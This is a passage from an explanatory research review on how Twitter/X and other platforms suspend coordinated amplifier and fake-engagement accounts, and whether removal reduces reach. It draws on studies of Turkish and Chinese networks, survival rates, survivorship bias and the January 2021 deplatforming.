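Some of the 7,973 live accounts may have belonged to ordinary AKP supporters, because a sincere supporter could easily have joined Twitter in 2020 and followed one of the 13 starting accounts. Merhi and colleagues say they did not study how many such people were in their data. They add that the party's grassroots methods, which include recruiting young members to post, make its operators very difficult to distinguish from ordinary supporters.

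Twitter later suspended 2,454 of the accounts, which is part of the evidence that at least those accounts belonged to the operation. But heated political arguments can also lead to suspensions for abuse.

Their other evidence comes from a language model they trained to distinguish the removed accounts from ordinary Turkish users. It classed 79 percent of the suspended live accounts that had tweeted as similar to the removed ones. Among the live accounts that Twitter had not suspended, it classed 4,181 as similar to the removed ones and 1,228 as ordinary. But the ordinary users in the training data were a roughly random selection of people who tweeted in Turkish, and most of them presumably did not campaign for the AKP. The model may therefore have learnt to recognise enthusiasm for the government instead of membership of an operation. Training it on known, independent AKP supporters as well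 would have made the test much better.

The 7,973 accounts are therefore best treated as suspects. The accounts that called themselves backups or announced a return are better evidence of rebuilding, although a real supporter who loses an account can also open a new one.

### China-linked networks in 2019, 2020 and 2026

A platform's own records can connect a new network to an old one more reliably than usernames can. In August 2019, Twitter disclosed 936 accounts from a Chinese state-backed campaign against protesters in Hong Kong. Twitter's *Information operations directed at Hong Kong* (2019) describes these accounts as the most active parts of the campaign. Twitter had also suspended a "spammy network" of about 200,000 other accounts.

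Many of the 200,000 accounts appeared only after Twitter began its suspensions. The operators immediately started replacing their accounts in enormous numbers, but Twitter said it suspended the new ones before they became substantially active. Twitter said it removed both the most active accounts and the mass of spam accounts around them.

The operators were back within a year. In June 2020 Twitter announced that it had removed the 23,750 core accounts and about 150,000 amplifiers that it attributed to China. Twitter called the network new, but said the technical links behind the attribution were consistent with activity it had disclosed in 2019. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of June 2020 Twitter takedowns linked to China, Russia and Turkey*, the company held the same state actor responsible for both. Merhi and colleagues applied their username comparison to the Chinese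 accounts Twitter published in September 2019 and in 2020, and found 151 likely replacements. They found only three when they compared two sets of Russian accounts.

The earlier takedown still had some value. Twitter said that what it had learnt from past Chinese operations helped it remove the 2020 network, and that it had caught most of the core accounts early. The operators could create new accounts, but had less time to build a following.

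Much less is known about the network X announced in August 2026. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* quotes X as saying it had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which 200 posted about American AI and energy policy. X also said it suspends accounts that violate its Authenticity policy. It did not disclose who ran the accounts, how long they had been active or what the rest of them did. DiResta asks whether the 200 formed a dedicated campaign or were a small part of a much larger spam operation.

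DiResta also points out that OpenAI had exposed what looks like part of the same network almost three months earlier. If so, some of the accounts may have stayed active on X in the meantime. She adds that X had largely stopped sharing information about such networks with other companies by early 2024.

The networks of 2019, 2020 and 2026 show that operators can assemble hundreds of thousands of accounts even after earlier bulk removals. Twitter reported technical links between the first two networks, but X has published no such link for the third, and their similar size isn't enough to show that the same operator ran all three.

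X suspended 13,000 accounts in October 2026 but did not say how large their networks were, so the share left in place is unknown. If the networks had 13,500 accounts in total, X removed almost all of them, but if they had 130,000, it left 90 percent in place. Sunil reports that X found the accounts through "proactive sweeps and investigations" before the US midterm elections, and that they had posted and amplified material about candidates across the political spectrum.

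### Fake engagement that outlasts the accounts

Researchers who buy fake engagement know how much they ordered, so they can measure how much of it a platform removes. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga has run such tests since 2019. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports the latest, from autumn 2025. The researchers spent €252 on comments, likes, shares and views for non-political posts they had created on seven platforms. They identified 30,011 fake accounts that delivered this engagement and checked how many remained five weeks later. They also tracked the engagement itself for four weeks.

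| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement still present after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

The seven platforms removed an average of 50.4 percent of the accounts, up from 13 percent in the 2024 test. For TikTok, the researchers report 68 percent in their table but 83 percent in their text. X also removed more engagement than in 2024, when 62 percent of it remained after four weeks.

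A post can keep its inflated count of likes after a platform removes the accounts behind them. VKontakte, a Russian social network, deleted 96 percent of the fake accounts, but Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that engagement from deleted accounts stayed on its posts. Bluesky removed more than half of the accounts but none of the engagement. The researchers checked the accounts a week later than the engagement, which could explain some of the gap but seems unlikely to explain all of it.

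After five weeks, the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts to the platforms. Five days later, no platform had removed more than a quarter of those reported. X had removed only 2.5 percent, although it had removed 82 percent earlier. This may be because X's automated systems had already caught the easy cases, leaving accounts that its reviewers did not recognise as fake or did not examine.

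The accounts that remain, like those of the retweet seller twishop, can keep working for other customers. On X, accounts from the test also reposted criticism of the European Union's Digital Services Act and of the US Democratic Party. On several platforms, others promoted videos and posts praising China's military.

### A simple model of replacement

An operator does not need any account to last if it can replace accounts quickly enough. When it adds accounts at a steady rate, the number live at any time is:

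live accounts = accounts created per day × mean lifetime in days

This is a case of Little's law, a result from the study of queues. If an operator creates 1,000 accounts a day and each lasts exactly 1.8 days, the accounts live at any moment are the 1,800 created in the previous 1.8 days.

| Accounts created per day | Mean lifetime in days | Live accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 1,800 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 900 |
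| 2,000 | 0.9 | 1,800 |

If the platform finds accounts twice as fast, it halves the number that are live. The operator can cancel this gain by creating accounts twice as fast. The platform would then suspend 2,000 accounts a day instead of 1,000, and its enforcement statistics would look better even though as many fake accounts were live as before.

These numbers loosely resemble those of Ichikawa and colleagues, whose 734,173 accounts work out at about 1,050 for each day of the study. But their 1.8 days is a median, while the formula needs a mean, and a few long-lived accounts can make the mean much larger. Suppose that of every 1,000 new accounts, 970 last 1.8 days and 30 last 300 days. The median lifetime is still 1.8 days, but the mean is:

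0.97 × 1.8 + 0.03 × 300 = 10.7 days

The operator now has about 10,700 live accounts, of which 9,000 are long-lived. Only 3 percent of the accounts it creates survive their first two days, yet these make up 84 percent of live accounts at any moment. Researchers who counted every account ever created would therefore find that nearly all disappeared within days, while those who sampled the live accounts on one afternoon would find mostly old ones. This difference may partly explain why some researchers report near-total removal and others keep finding accounts that have lasted for years.

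In the model, a one-off takedown sets an operator back far more if it removes long-lived accounts. If the platform removes all 10,700 accounts in one day and then returns to ordinary enforcement, the operator replaces its short-lived accounts in less than two days. After ten days it has replaced only 300 of its 9,000 long-lived accounts, and it needs 300 days to replace them all. Short-lived accounts return so quickly that the platform has to keep suspending them every day.

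To keep forty amplifiers running, the tram consultancy needs about 13 new accounts a month if each survives for 90 days, but about 670 if each survives for 1.8 days. That may still be affordable, since fake X accounts cost about one euro cent each in the 2025 test. But somebody has to give each account a name and a profile picture, and every replacement starts without followers.

Operators can also stockpile accounts, and then the rate that matters is how many they activate per day. *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, on spam that floods Chinese-language searches during political unrest. In January 2026 Bier blamed the Chinese government and said that it had "a pool of 5–10 million accounts" registered before he tightened sign-ups. This is one executive's estimate from a short reply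 on X, and nobody outside the company can check it. If it is roughly right, even 5 million accounts would last an operator more than 13 years at 1,000 activations a day, or 500 days at 10,000 a day, without any new registrations.

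## Are the most active amplifiers spared, and why?

There is good evidence that many very active amplifiers survive, but little that their activity protects them. Researchers who follow these accounts often find most of them still on the platform a year or more later. High activity protects an account only if similar accounts that post less are more likely to disappear. If a platform suspends 6 percent of its busiest amplifiers and 1 percent of everyone else, nearly all the amplifiers survive, even though they were six times as likely to be suspended. Most of the evidence concerns ordinary enforcement, not takedowns.

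### A thousand heavy reposters in Germany

*How Influencers and Multipliers Drive Polarization and Issue Alignment on Twitter/X* (Pournaki, Gaisbauer and Olbrich, 2025) uses 19.1 million German-language tweets about trending topics, collected between March 2021 and July 2023. From the 700,025 users, the researchers picked the 1,000 who reposted others most often and the 1,000 who were reposted most often. The two groups hardly overlapped. In December 2024, about 17 months after the collection ended, the researchers checked the status of the accounts.

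| Group | Still active | Deleted | Suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 users who reposted most | 847 | 89 | 64 |
| 1,000 most reposted users | 880 | 87 | 33 |

The platform had suspended the heavy reposters about twice as often. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval: roughly 1 to 5 percentage points). But about 85 percent of the heavy reposters were still active.

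The most reposted users were mainly politicians, journalists, activists, bloggers and media outlets, and X may have reasons to leave such accounts alone. A random sample of users would have been a better comparison, but Pournaki and colleagues don't report a suspension rate for one. So we can't tell whether a rate of 6.4 percent is high or low for German users who argue about politics.

The cut-off for the top 1,000 was also lower than the name suggests, at about 1,150 reposts over 835 days, or 1.4 a day. The researchers counted only reposts on the trending topics they collected, so these users must have reposted more in total. But some may never have come close to the hundreds of reposts a day made by the angry resident in the tram example.

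It is unclear whether the heavy reposters were real people. Most were not public figures, and their profiles rarely revealed who they were. Accounts from a bot farm often share a creation date, but no more than three heavy reposters with the same political leaning had joined on the same day. Pournaki and colleagues considered only four accounts almost certainly automated, because they posted so steadily around the clock or at such regular times. These checks would miss an operator who bought old accounts and employed people to run them during the day. The researchers also noticed that prominent users in both political camps sometimes told their followers to follow particular lists of accounts, most of them heavy reposters. They mention this as a possible first sign of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, though fans and party activists also recommend accounts to one another.

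X did not announce a takedown of these accounts, and they may never have belonged to a network. Their survival shows what happens to heavy reposters when nobody is specifically looking for them.

### Accounts that spread false news in 2016

A Knight Foundation report found similarly high survival several years earlier. It mapped Twitter accounts that had repeatedly linked to fake and conspiracy news around the 2016 US presidential election. By mid-April 2018, 89 percent of the mapped accounts were still active, according to a copy of the report republished by Brewminate (2019). So were more than 90 of the 100 accounts that had spread the most fake news before the election. With only 100 accounts in the second group, the difference between these rates is not meaningful, so the busiest accounts survived about as often as the rest.

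Twitter announced a purge of fake accounts in July 2018, but in October WAER (2018), a public radio station, reported that more than 80 percent of the accounts were still posting. Poynter (2018), a journalism institute, estimated that together they posted more than a million tweets a day.

The German reposters may have broken no rules, but the Knight researchers thought a large majority of the 100 busiest accounts in their study clearly engaged in "spammy behavior" that Twitter prohibited. If they were right, Twitter failed to enforce its rules against accounts that were easy to find. This is the best evidence that very active rule-breakers could last for years, but it is old. Twitter later changed its enforcement several times, and its June 2020 removals included some very active Turkish amplifiers.

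### New accounts go first

In *How does Twitter account moderation work?*, Pierri, Luceri and colleagues (2022) looked at suspensions within weeks instead of years. They collected about 270 million tweets on Russia's invasion of Ukraine and that spring's French presidential election, then checked on 23 May 2022 which of the accounts Twitter had suspended.

| Event | Suspended, of accounts created during the collection | Suspended, of older accounts |
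|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Ukraine | 14.1% | 1.2% |
| French election | 8.8% | 0.7% |

Twitter suspended new accounts roughly twelve to thirteen times as often as older ones, if the rates for older accounts are calculated from the paper's counts for each event. Those counts do not fit the much larger total of almost two million suspended accounts that the paper also mentions. Half of the suspended new accounts lasted no more than a day.

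Reposting does not seem to be why accounts were suspended. When Pierri and colleagues compared accounts with similar numbers of tweets, the suspended ones had replied more, reposted less and sent a smaller share of original posts than those that remained. Many were apparently pushing spam or abuse into other people's conversations, which is different from amplifying an originator.

The researchers also found that Twitter generally suspended the more active accounts later. This pattern would appear even if activity did not protect an account, so it is not direct evidence of protection.

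### Survivorship bias

An account that lasts longer has more time to post. If researchers measure activity by total posts, the surviving accounts will look more active even if the platform ignores activity when choosing which accounts to remove. This is a form of *survivorship bias*, the error of drawing conclusions from a group selected partly by survival.

Suppose an operator starts 1,000 identical accounts on the same day, each reposting 20 times a day. At the end of every 30-day month, the platform suspends a random half of the remaining accounts.

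| Fate after three months | Accounts | Total reposts per account |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended after one month | 500 | 600 |
| Suspended after two months | 250 | 1,200 |
| Suspended after three months | 125 | 1,800 |
| Still active | 125 | 1,800 |

The platform removed accounts at random, and every account reposted at the same rate, so the accounts with the most reposts are those that were active longest. Half of the 250 accounts with the most reposts are still active, compared with none of the other 750. An analyst who knew only the totals might wrongly conclude that the platform spares its most active amplifiers.

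The German figures have this problem too. An account that Twitter suspended in April 2021 had only weeks to make the 1,150 reposts it needed to enter the top 1,000. Heavy reposters that Twitter suspended quickly are therefore missing from the group, and the survival rate of all accounts that began reposting at that pace could be well below 85 percent.

Measuring posts per day instead of total posts helps, but it can introduce the opposite error. Pierri and colleagues found that suspended accounts left less time between tweets than active ones did, but they compared only accounts with at least ten tweets in the collection. An account suspended after one day could reach ten tweets only by posting quickly, while an account that stayed up could take two months. The shorter gaps therefore may not mean that Twitter targets hyper-active users.

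For a fairer test, researchers would measure how much each account reposts in one week, then spend a year tracking every account still up at the end of that week. They could then compare busy and quiet accounts of the same age that post about the same subjects. They would need frequent status checks and a large sample of quiet accounts, and both became much harder to get after Twitter ended free access to its data.

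### Accounts that other users suspected

*When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) comes closer to comparing similar accounts. It uses internal records from Botometer, a public tool run by Indiana University that estimates how likely an account is to be automated. Elmas used these records to find 834,749 Twitter accounts that the public had looked up between September 2020 and June 2023, then checked whether they still appeared in a 1 percent sample of all tweets between 14 and 104 days after somebody first looked them up. The comparison group was accounts that nobody would look up for at least another 120 days.

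| Days on which the account appeared in the sample in the previous 90 | Vanished, of accounts looked up | Vanished, of accounts not yet looked up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.7% | 40.5% |
| 2–3 | 27.8% | 21.4% |
| 4–7 | 14.0% | 8.2% |
| 8–30 | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| 31–90 | 3.3% | 0.7% |

Both columns fall steeply as activity rises, largely because of the sampling. A 1 percent sample has about a 40 percent chance (0.99⁹⁰) of missing every post from an account that posts once a day for 90 days, but almost no chance if the account posts 20 times a day. A quiet account can therefore "vanish" while still posting, whereas a hyper-active one has to stop or nearly stop.

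Comparing the two columns within a row is more informative. At every level of activity, suspected accounts vanished more often than the others, and among the most active accounts they vanished almost five times as often. High activity evidently did not cancel out whatever made suspected accounts more likely to go quiet.

The true gap is probably smaller, because the comparison group also has survivorship bias. Botometer scores an account from its recent posts, so an account that Twitter suspended in the meantime could not normally have been scored 120 days later. Such accounts would not have entered the comparison group, which explains some of the low rates in the right-hand column.

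Accounts that vanished from the sample were not necessarily suspended, either. In August 2026 Elmas looked up 5,000 of the accounts on X. X had suspended 11.0 percent of those that had vanished from the sample and 13.3 percent of those that had not.

X or its predecessor had suspended 22.3 percent of the 801 accounts that at least five people had looked up on the same day, compared with an estimated 12.9 percent of looked-up accounts in general. After adjusting for followers, total posts, political content, bot score and the date, Elmas still found that their odds of suspension were 2.28 times as high. Many of these accounts were amplifiers. Of those with tweets in the sample from the day they were looked up, about 69 percent were mainly reposting.

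These figures count against the idea that platforms spare conspicuous amplifiers. They don't show that public suspicion led to the suspensions, since users and the company may have noticed the same behaviour independently. Nearly 59 percent of the 801 accounts were also still reachable in 2026, at least three years after the many lookups.

### How long hired retweeters last

In most of this research, nobody knows for certain which accounts were fake. *Characterizing Retweet Bots* (Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer, 2021) avoided this problem by studying accounts that had delivered paid retweets. Golbeck had earlier created a Twitter account with no followers, posted 18 deliberately dull tweets and bought 100 retweets for each. About three and a half years later, 862 of the accounts that delivered these retweets had still not been suspended.

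To find more retweet bots, Golbeck had also collected the accounts that retweeted other posts that the hired accounts had promoted. Twitter had suspended 5,332 of these 6,112 accounts, or 87 percent. The rest may have included genuine users, so Elmas and colleagues left them out of their analysis.

The suspended accounts seem to have been created in bulk, since about 70 percent dated from just four days in October 2013. Many were retweeting by April 2015, and most stopped around September 2017, about two and a half years later. It is unclear whether Twitter's suspensions stopped them or came after the seller had abandoned them.

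Most of the 862 surviving accounts appear to have been stolen from real people. They were created mainly between 2009 and 2013 and had ordinary histories until March 2017, when they suddenly began retweeting in bulk. Thirty-three owners posted that they had been hacked, and one complained about more than 2,000 retweets that they couldn't delete.

The stolen accounts worked for only about six months. On 25 August 2017, 379 of them were active, but the next day only 17 were. Elmas and colleagues suspect that Twitter restricted the accounts without suspending them, perhaps by asking for phone verification. If so, Twitter stopped the amplification and left the accounts in place for their owners, but anyone who later counted suspensions would have recorded 862 accounts as enforcement failures.

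The hired accounts were not hyper-active either. On their busiest day, 70 percent of the survivors posted between 25 and 40 times. Earlier researchers had used 50 posts in a day as a threshold for identifying bots, but only 16 percent of the survivors ever reached it, compared with 42 percent of the genuine users in the comparison group. Suspending every account that reached the threshold would therefore have caught a larger share of the real people than of the hired retweeters. A seller with thousands of accounts can deliver a large order without any of them posting heavily.

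The sellers in Golbeck's test may not be typical, and other researchers had chosen the genuine users for their own purposes. But if operators generally give each account this little work, the most active amplifiers on a platform will often be enthusiasts, and the hired accounts will rank somewhere in the middle.

### Who posts this much?

In the United States, some of the heaviest sharers of false news are real voters who are middle-aged or older. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, followed 664,391 registered voters during the 2020 presidential election. Of these, 2,107 people, or 0.3 percent, shared 80 percent of the group's links to fake news sites. These "supersharers" were 58 years old on average, and 59 percent were women. Reposts made up about three quarters of their tweets, compared with a third for the average voter in the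 study.

Baribi-Bartov and colleagues used Botometer scores and manual checks to estimate that at most 7.1 percent of the supersharers were bots, with a confidence interval from 2.0 to 12.2 percent. The supersharers posted at similar times of day to other users, took similar breaks between posts and were no more likely to use apps that support automation. The researchers concluded that most supersharers probably reposted by hand, although they could not rule out more sophisticated software.

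This doesn't mean that 93 percent of all hyper-active amplifiers are real people, because the researchers set out to study real people. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (2024), they found the voters' accounts by matching unusual combinations of name and place to electoral records, which an invented persona would rarely match. The accounts also had to have been active at some point between January 2014 and March 2017, and again in 2020. Every supersharer had therefore kept an account for more than three years before the election, and the study could not include any whose account Twitter had removed by then.

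The supersharers also posted less often than their name suggests. They averaged 18.5 tweets with links a day, of which 2.8 linked to fake news sites. One person with a phone could easily post that many in an evening.

Accounts that originate posts have fared differently from those that amplify them. *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter* (DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2022) identified 250 accounts whose links to unreliable sites attracted the most retweets, or most consistently attracted many, in early 2020. Of those still active when the researchers classified them, about half were political accounts, including anonymous partisans, well-known pundits and the official accounts of both main US parties. Others belonged to media outlets and their staff.

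Twitter had suspended 111 of the 250, or 44 percent. Phys.org (2024), a science news site, links many of these suspensions to Twitter's campaign against disinformation in 2020. The rate is far higher than the 6.4 percent among Germany's heavy reposters, but the accounts differed in country, period and subject as well as in role. The suspensions still show that Twitter could remove a large share of very influential accounts when it made the effort.

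Twitter was much less likely to suspend prominent superspreaders. It had verified 48 of the 250, which at the time meant that it had confirmed who they were. Only 3 percent of the suspended accounts were verified, so Twitter had suspended about three of the 48 verified accounts, compared with roughly 108 of the 202 others. Accounts with more than 150,000 followers were also less likely to have been suspended. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that companies may fear bad publicity and political pressure, and they point to internal Facebook documents about a programme that exempted high-profile users from some or all of its rules. If prominence protects accounts, it mostly protects originators. The median supersharer had 1,148 followers, far more than the typical voter's 163, but suspending an account of that size is unlikely to bring a company bad publicity.

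High activity is also a poor guide to coordination. Cinelli and colleagues studied retweets before the 2019 British general election and classed 1,192 of 205,277 retweeters, about 0.6 percent, as coordinated. They concluded that an account can be very active without being coordinated. The exact share depends heavily on their threshold, because they counted only accounts connected by the most similar 1 percent of pairings, and a looser threshold would have produced more. They also describe all the retweeters as belonging to the most active 1 percent of users, but 205,277 people are about 17 percent of the 1.18 million in their full collection, so many of them can't have been exceptionally active. Coordinated accounts did repost sooner, after an average of 259 minutes, compared with 354 for other accounts.

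### Possible reasons for survival

Busy amplifiers might avoid suspension for at least five plausible reasons. Evidence that one of these conditions exists does not by itself show that it keeps accounts from being suspended.

| Possible reason | Evidence that the condition exists | Evidence that it keeps amplifiers up |
|---|---|---|
| Many are real people who break no rule | Strong | Moderate |
| Platforms want to avoid suspending real users | Moderate | Indirect |
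| Reposters write little that breaks content rules | Moderate | Weak and mixed |
| Old accounts look trustworthy | Strong | Moderate |
| Activity earns money | Moderate | Very weak |

**Real people.** A platform that enforces its rules correctly will leave sincere, unpaid users alone, even annoying ones. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues suggest that many supersharers escaped Twitter's purges of inauthentic accounts because they did not use automation. This is plausible, but they did not compare the supersharers with automated accounts that shared as much. It also doesn't explain the Knight Foundation's 100 busiest accounts, if most of those were breaking the spam rules. So this reason probably explains many survivors, but not all.

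Platforms may spare some amplifiers to avoid suspending real users. Among the hired retweeters, 86 percent had histories that were at least 80 percent reposts, compared with 9 percent of genuine accounts. If a platform suspended every account that met this threshold, most of the people it suspended would be real, because genuine accounts far outnumber fake ones. Elmas and colleagues warn that such a rule would probably misclassify thousands of users who just like to promote their favourite accounts. Any company that cares about losing customers therefore has a reason to be cautious. We can only infer how much caution X or Meta applies to amplifiers, because their internal thresholds are secret.

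Heavy reposters may be spared because they give moderators little to judge. Moderators and software can examine what an originator writes, but an account that only reposts has written nothing. The accounts that Twitter suspended in 2022 had a low share of reposts, which fits this explanation. Two annotators also labelled 800 tweets without knowing which accounts had been suspended, and they found more spam and abuse in the suspended accounts' tweets. This fits too, but the sample included no reposts, so it can't show whether reposting abuse carries less risk of suspension than writing it. In Germany, heavy reposters lost more accounts than the users whose posts they spread. That doesn't refute the explanation, since many of the most reposted users were politicians and newspapers, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if reposting were safe.

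**Age.** Pierri and colleagues think that Twitter may have used account age to find suspicious accounts quickly. Operators act as though age matters. The bulk-made retweeters sat idle for about a year and a half before they started retweeting. Elmas (2023) reports in *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* that operators who faked trending topics in Turkey responded to six mass purges by deploying bots that were already years old. But some of the gap in suspension rates between new and old accounts must arise because more of the new ones are fake. A platform that ignored age would still suspend new accounts more often if they misbehaved more often. Older accounts do get suspended, too. Pierri and colleagues cite earlier work on more than two million suspended accounts, over 60 percent of which had been active for more than two years.

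X shares advertising revenue with some of its users, and Elmas argues in the Botometer study that the scheme has inadvertently rewarded bot farms for generating engagement. This gives people a reason to run busy accounts and to replace the ones they lose. Platforms also earn more from advertising when users are active, so they might hesitate to remove their busiest users, though having this motive doesn't prove that they act on it. X could test this by comparing suspension rates for accounts inside and outside the revenue scheme that are the same age and post equally often.

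## Does removing amplifiers reduce what people see?

If a platform suspended its busiest amplifiers, the number of reposts would fall. But people might not see less of what those accounts promoted, because an account can repost many times without reaching anyone new.

### Reposts and reach

Suppose the shopkeeper persona in the tram example has 500 followers who are real people. All forty amplifiers repost one of its posts, but their only followers are other accounts in the network. The angry resident reposts it too. She has 300 followers, of whom 100 already follow the shopkeeper. If people see only what the accounts they follow post or repost, 700 real people can see the post.

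| Accounts suspended | Reposts left | Real people who can see the post |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 700 |
| The forty amplifiers | 1 | 700 |
| The resident | 40 | 500 |
| The shopkeeper | 0 | 0 |

An account adds reach only if some people would not have seen the post without that account. The forty amplifiers made 98 percent of the reposts but added no reach.

The table leaves out recommendations. X also shows people posts from accounts they don't follow. If forty quick reposts lead its software to recommend a post to strangers, the amplifiers add reach even if they have no followers. Many operators probably hope for this. The gain may be small. *Attentional DoS* (Toya, Sugano and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which the added exposure from Twitter's trending list produced only a modest number of extra posts.

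Di Marco, Brunetti and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Evaluation of Nodes Influence in Information Cascades*, estimated how many ordinary users reposted tweets they had received from coordinated accounts. They reconstructed the paths of 49,331 tweets about the 2019 British general election, assuming that each user who reposted a tweet had got it from the most recent reposter they followed. They measured the coordinated accounts' influence on a tweet as the number of other users who reposted it directly from one of those accounts. If the resident and one neighbour repost the shopkeeper's post directly from amplifiers, the influence is two, however many of the forty amplifiers reposted it.

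The researchers then calculated the most influence that the same number of accounts could have had from better positions along each path. The real coordinated accounts had far less, and their positions looked close to random. This is a harsh standard because it requires knowing who later reposted each tweet, which no operator knows in advance. The calculation also leaves out everyone who read a tweet without reposting it. Still, it provides no evidence that these accounts were good at getting posts to people who would spread them further.

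### Reposting the same post again and again

On X, a user can undo a repost and then repost the same post, which puts it back into followers' timelines. Toya and colleagues studied this practice in 4.43 billion reposts, made from April 2025 to March 2026, of popular posts that X had classified as Japanese. They called an account a repeater if it had reposted the same post at least three times. They found 357,044 repeaters and 8.7 million *repeat pairs*, each made up of one account and one post that it kept reposting.

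The 8,685 most active accounts, or 2.43 percent of the repeaters, made 88.0 percent of the repeat pairs. They repeated nearly 900 posts each on average, compared with three for the other repeaters. One account repeated a single post 4,437 times, the highest count for any account and post.

If repeats win new readers, posts with many early repeats should reach more people than similar posts without them. Toya and colleagues had no data on how many people viewed each post, so they counted the different accounts that reacted to it. They also estimated each repeater's usual reach as the median number of new people who reacted within six hours of its repost, using posts that the account had reposted only once in the previous 30 days.

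They then paired posts that had started out alike. Suppose a post appears at 8 p.m. on a Tuesday and somebody repeats it within six hours. Its match is a post that nobody repeated, which appeared in the same month, at the same hour and also on a weekday. After six hours, about the same number of people have reacted to each post, and the reactions have grown along similar curves. If 1,200 people have reacted to the repeated post after seven days and 2,000 to its match, the ratio is 0.6.

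| Usual reach of the main repeater | Repeats in first hour | Repeats in first 3 hours | Repeats in first 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Middle third | 1.11 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Highest third | 1.30 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| All | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The paper gives these results as logarithms, so a difference of −0.50 means a ratio of e^−0.50, or 0.61. Posts repeated by low-reach accounts ended up less than half as large as their matches. Posts repeated by high-reach accounts did much better, and in the first-hour comparison they grew 30 percent larger than their matches.

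More repeats were not associated with more readers. In the three-hour comparison, doubling the number of repeats was associated with a final audience about 12 percent smaller, relative to the match, while doubling the main repeater's usual reach was associated with an audience about 13 percent larger.

Toya and colleagues also compared repeated posts with posts that a repeater of similar reach had reposted only once. Most of the difference disappeared in this comparison. In four of the five time windows, the repeated posts ended up between 6 percent smaller and 4 percent larger than the single-repost posts. In the one-hour window, they ended up about 20 percent larger.

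None of this proves that repeating a post is useless, because the accounts chose which posts to repeat. If the tram consultancy tells its amplifiers to repeat only posts that are doing badly, those posts will do worse than average even if every repeat wins a few readers. If a group repeats a post that is already spreading quickly, it will seem to have caused the post's success. Matching posts on their early growth reduces this problem but can't remove it, since two posts that grew equally in their first six hours may differ in how much further they would spread on their own. X could settle the question by hiding a random half of all repeats from followers and comparing the results.

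The matching also left out most of the data, because only 0.5 to 7.2 percent of the repeated posts had a suitable match, depending on the time window. The data covered only posts that set off at least 1,000 reactions, so a post that amplifiers raised from 20 readers to 200 would not appear.

About four fifths of the repeats came from groups of habitual repeaters promoting posts written only in Chinese characters, most of which seemed to be commercial spam. Toya and colleagues excluded these posts from the growth comparisons, so the comparisons provide little evidence about what would happen if X suspended the 8,685 accounts, many of which spent their time on the excluded posts. They do show that a high repeat count is poor evidence that many people saw a post.

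### The mass suspension after 6 January 2021

The largest removal studied in this way followed the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Within days, Twitter suspended about 70,000 accounts for spreading misinformation, as well as Donald Trump's. David Lazer and colleagues analysed the effects in *Nature* in 2024, using a panel of Twitter users they had matched to US voter records.

The panel had 599,686 members who had posted at least one link during the 2020 election cycle, according to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*. Between 8 and 12 January, Twitter suspended 1,361 of them, about 0.2 percent, who had shared 24.13 percent of the panel's misinformation. If they would otherwise have kept sharing it at the same rate, and nobody else had changed their behavior, suspending them would have cut the panel's misinformation by about a quarter. Scimex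 also reports that tweets with links to misinformation fell by an average of 103 a day.

Of the panel members who kept their accounts, 26.4 percent had followed at least one suspended account. These followers reposted less misinformation after the suspensions, partly because the suspended accounts' posts were no longer there to repost.

Some of the heaviest sharers also left or went quiet. *Study shows banning false information traffickers online can improve public discourse* (2024), a University of California release, describes about 600 "super sharers", the panel's top 0.1 percent in the months before the attack. Their number fell by more than half after the suspensions. The number of people sharing material from QAnon, a pro-Trump conspiracy theory, fell from about 650 to about 200 within two weeks. Many of these people left Twitter by choice. But a group picked for its extreme activity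 in one period will usually be less active in the next, so some of the fall among super sharers might have happened without the suspensions.

The effect of the suspensions is very hard to separate from the effects of everything else that happened that week. Congress confirmed Joe Biden's victory in the early hours of 7 January, one day before the suspensions began, so the people contesting the result lost their main objective. Many may also have been shocked by the violence or afraid of prosecution. Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol Reduced*, note that misinformation on Twitter dropped straight after Trump won in 2016, but stayed relatively high from the November 2020 election until 6 January. It might therefore have dropped in January 2021 even without the suspensions, because the contest was over.

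Comparing followers of the suspended accounts with other users helps account for the effect of the news, which both groups saw. But the followers had shared more misinformation before the suspensions. They probably cared more about the election dispute and may have reacted more strongly when it ended. Miller and Hendrix report that the researchers concluded the suspensions reduced misinformation but could not reliably estimate by how much.

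Cody Buntain and others, however, found no significant change in expression on mainstream platforms after the same suspensions, according to TRAILS's *Study Sheds Light on How Deplatforming After the Jan. 6 Riot Impacted*. Both results can be right, since people can stop sharing links to unreliable sites without changing how they talk about politics.

The January suspensions also can't isolate the effect of removing amplifiers, because Twitter removed Trump, well-known activists and influential QAnon promoters along with less prominent accounts. This took away much of the material that amplifiers would have spread. Other evidence suggests that removing originators reduces the attention they get. One year after platforms banned 101 influencers, attention to them had fallen by 64 percent on Google and 43 percent on Wikipedia, according to Tech Policy Press' *Deplatforming Reduces Overall Attention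 to Online Figures*. Nobody has comparable figures for accounts that mostly repost.

### Eight accounts in Arizona

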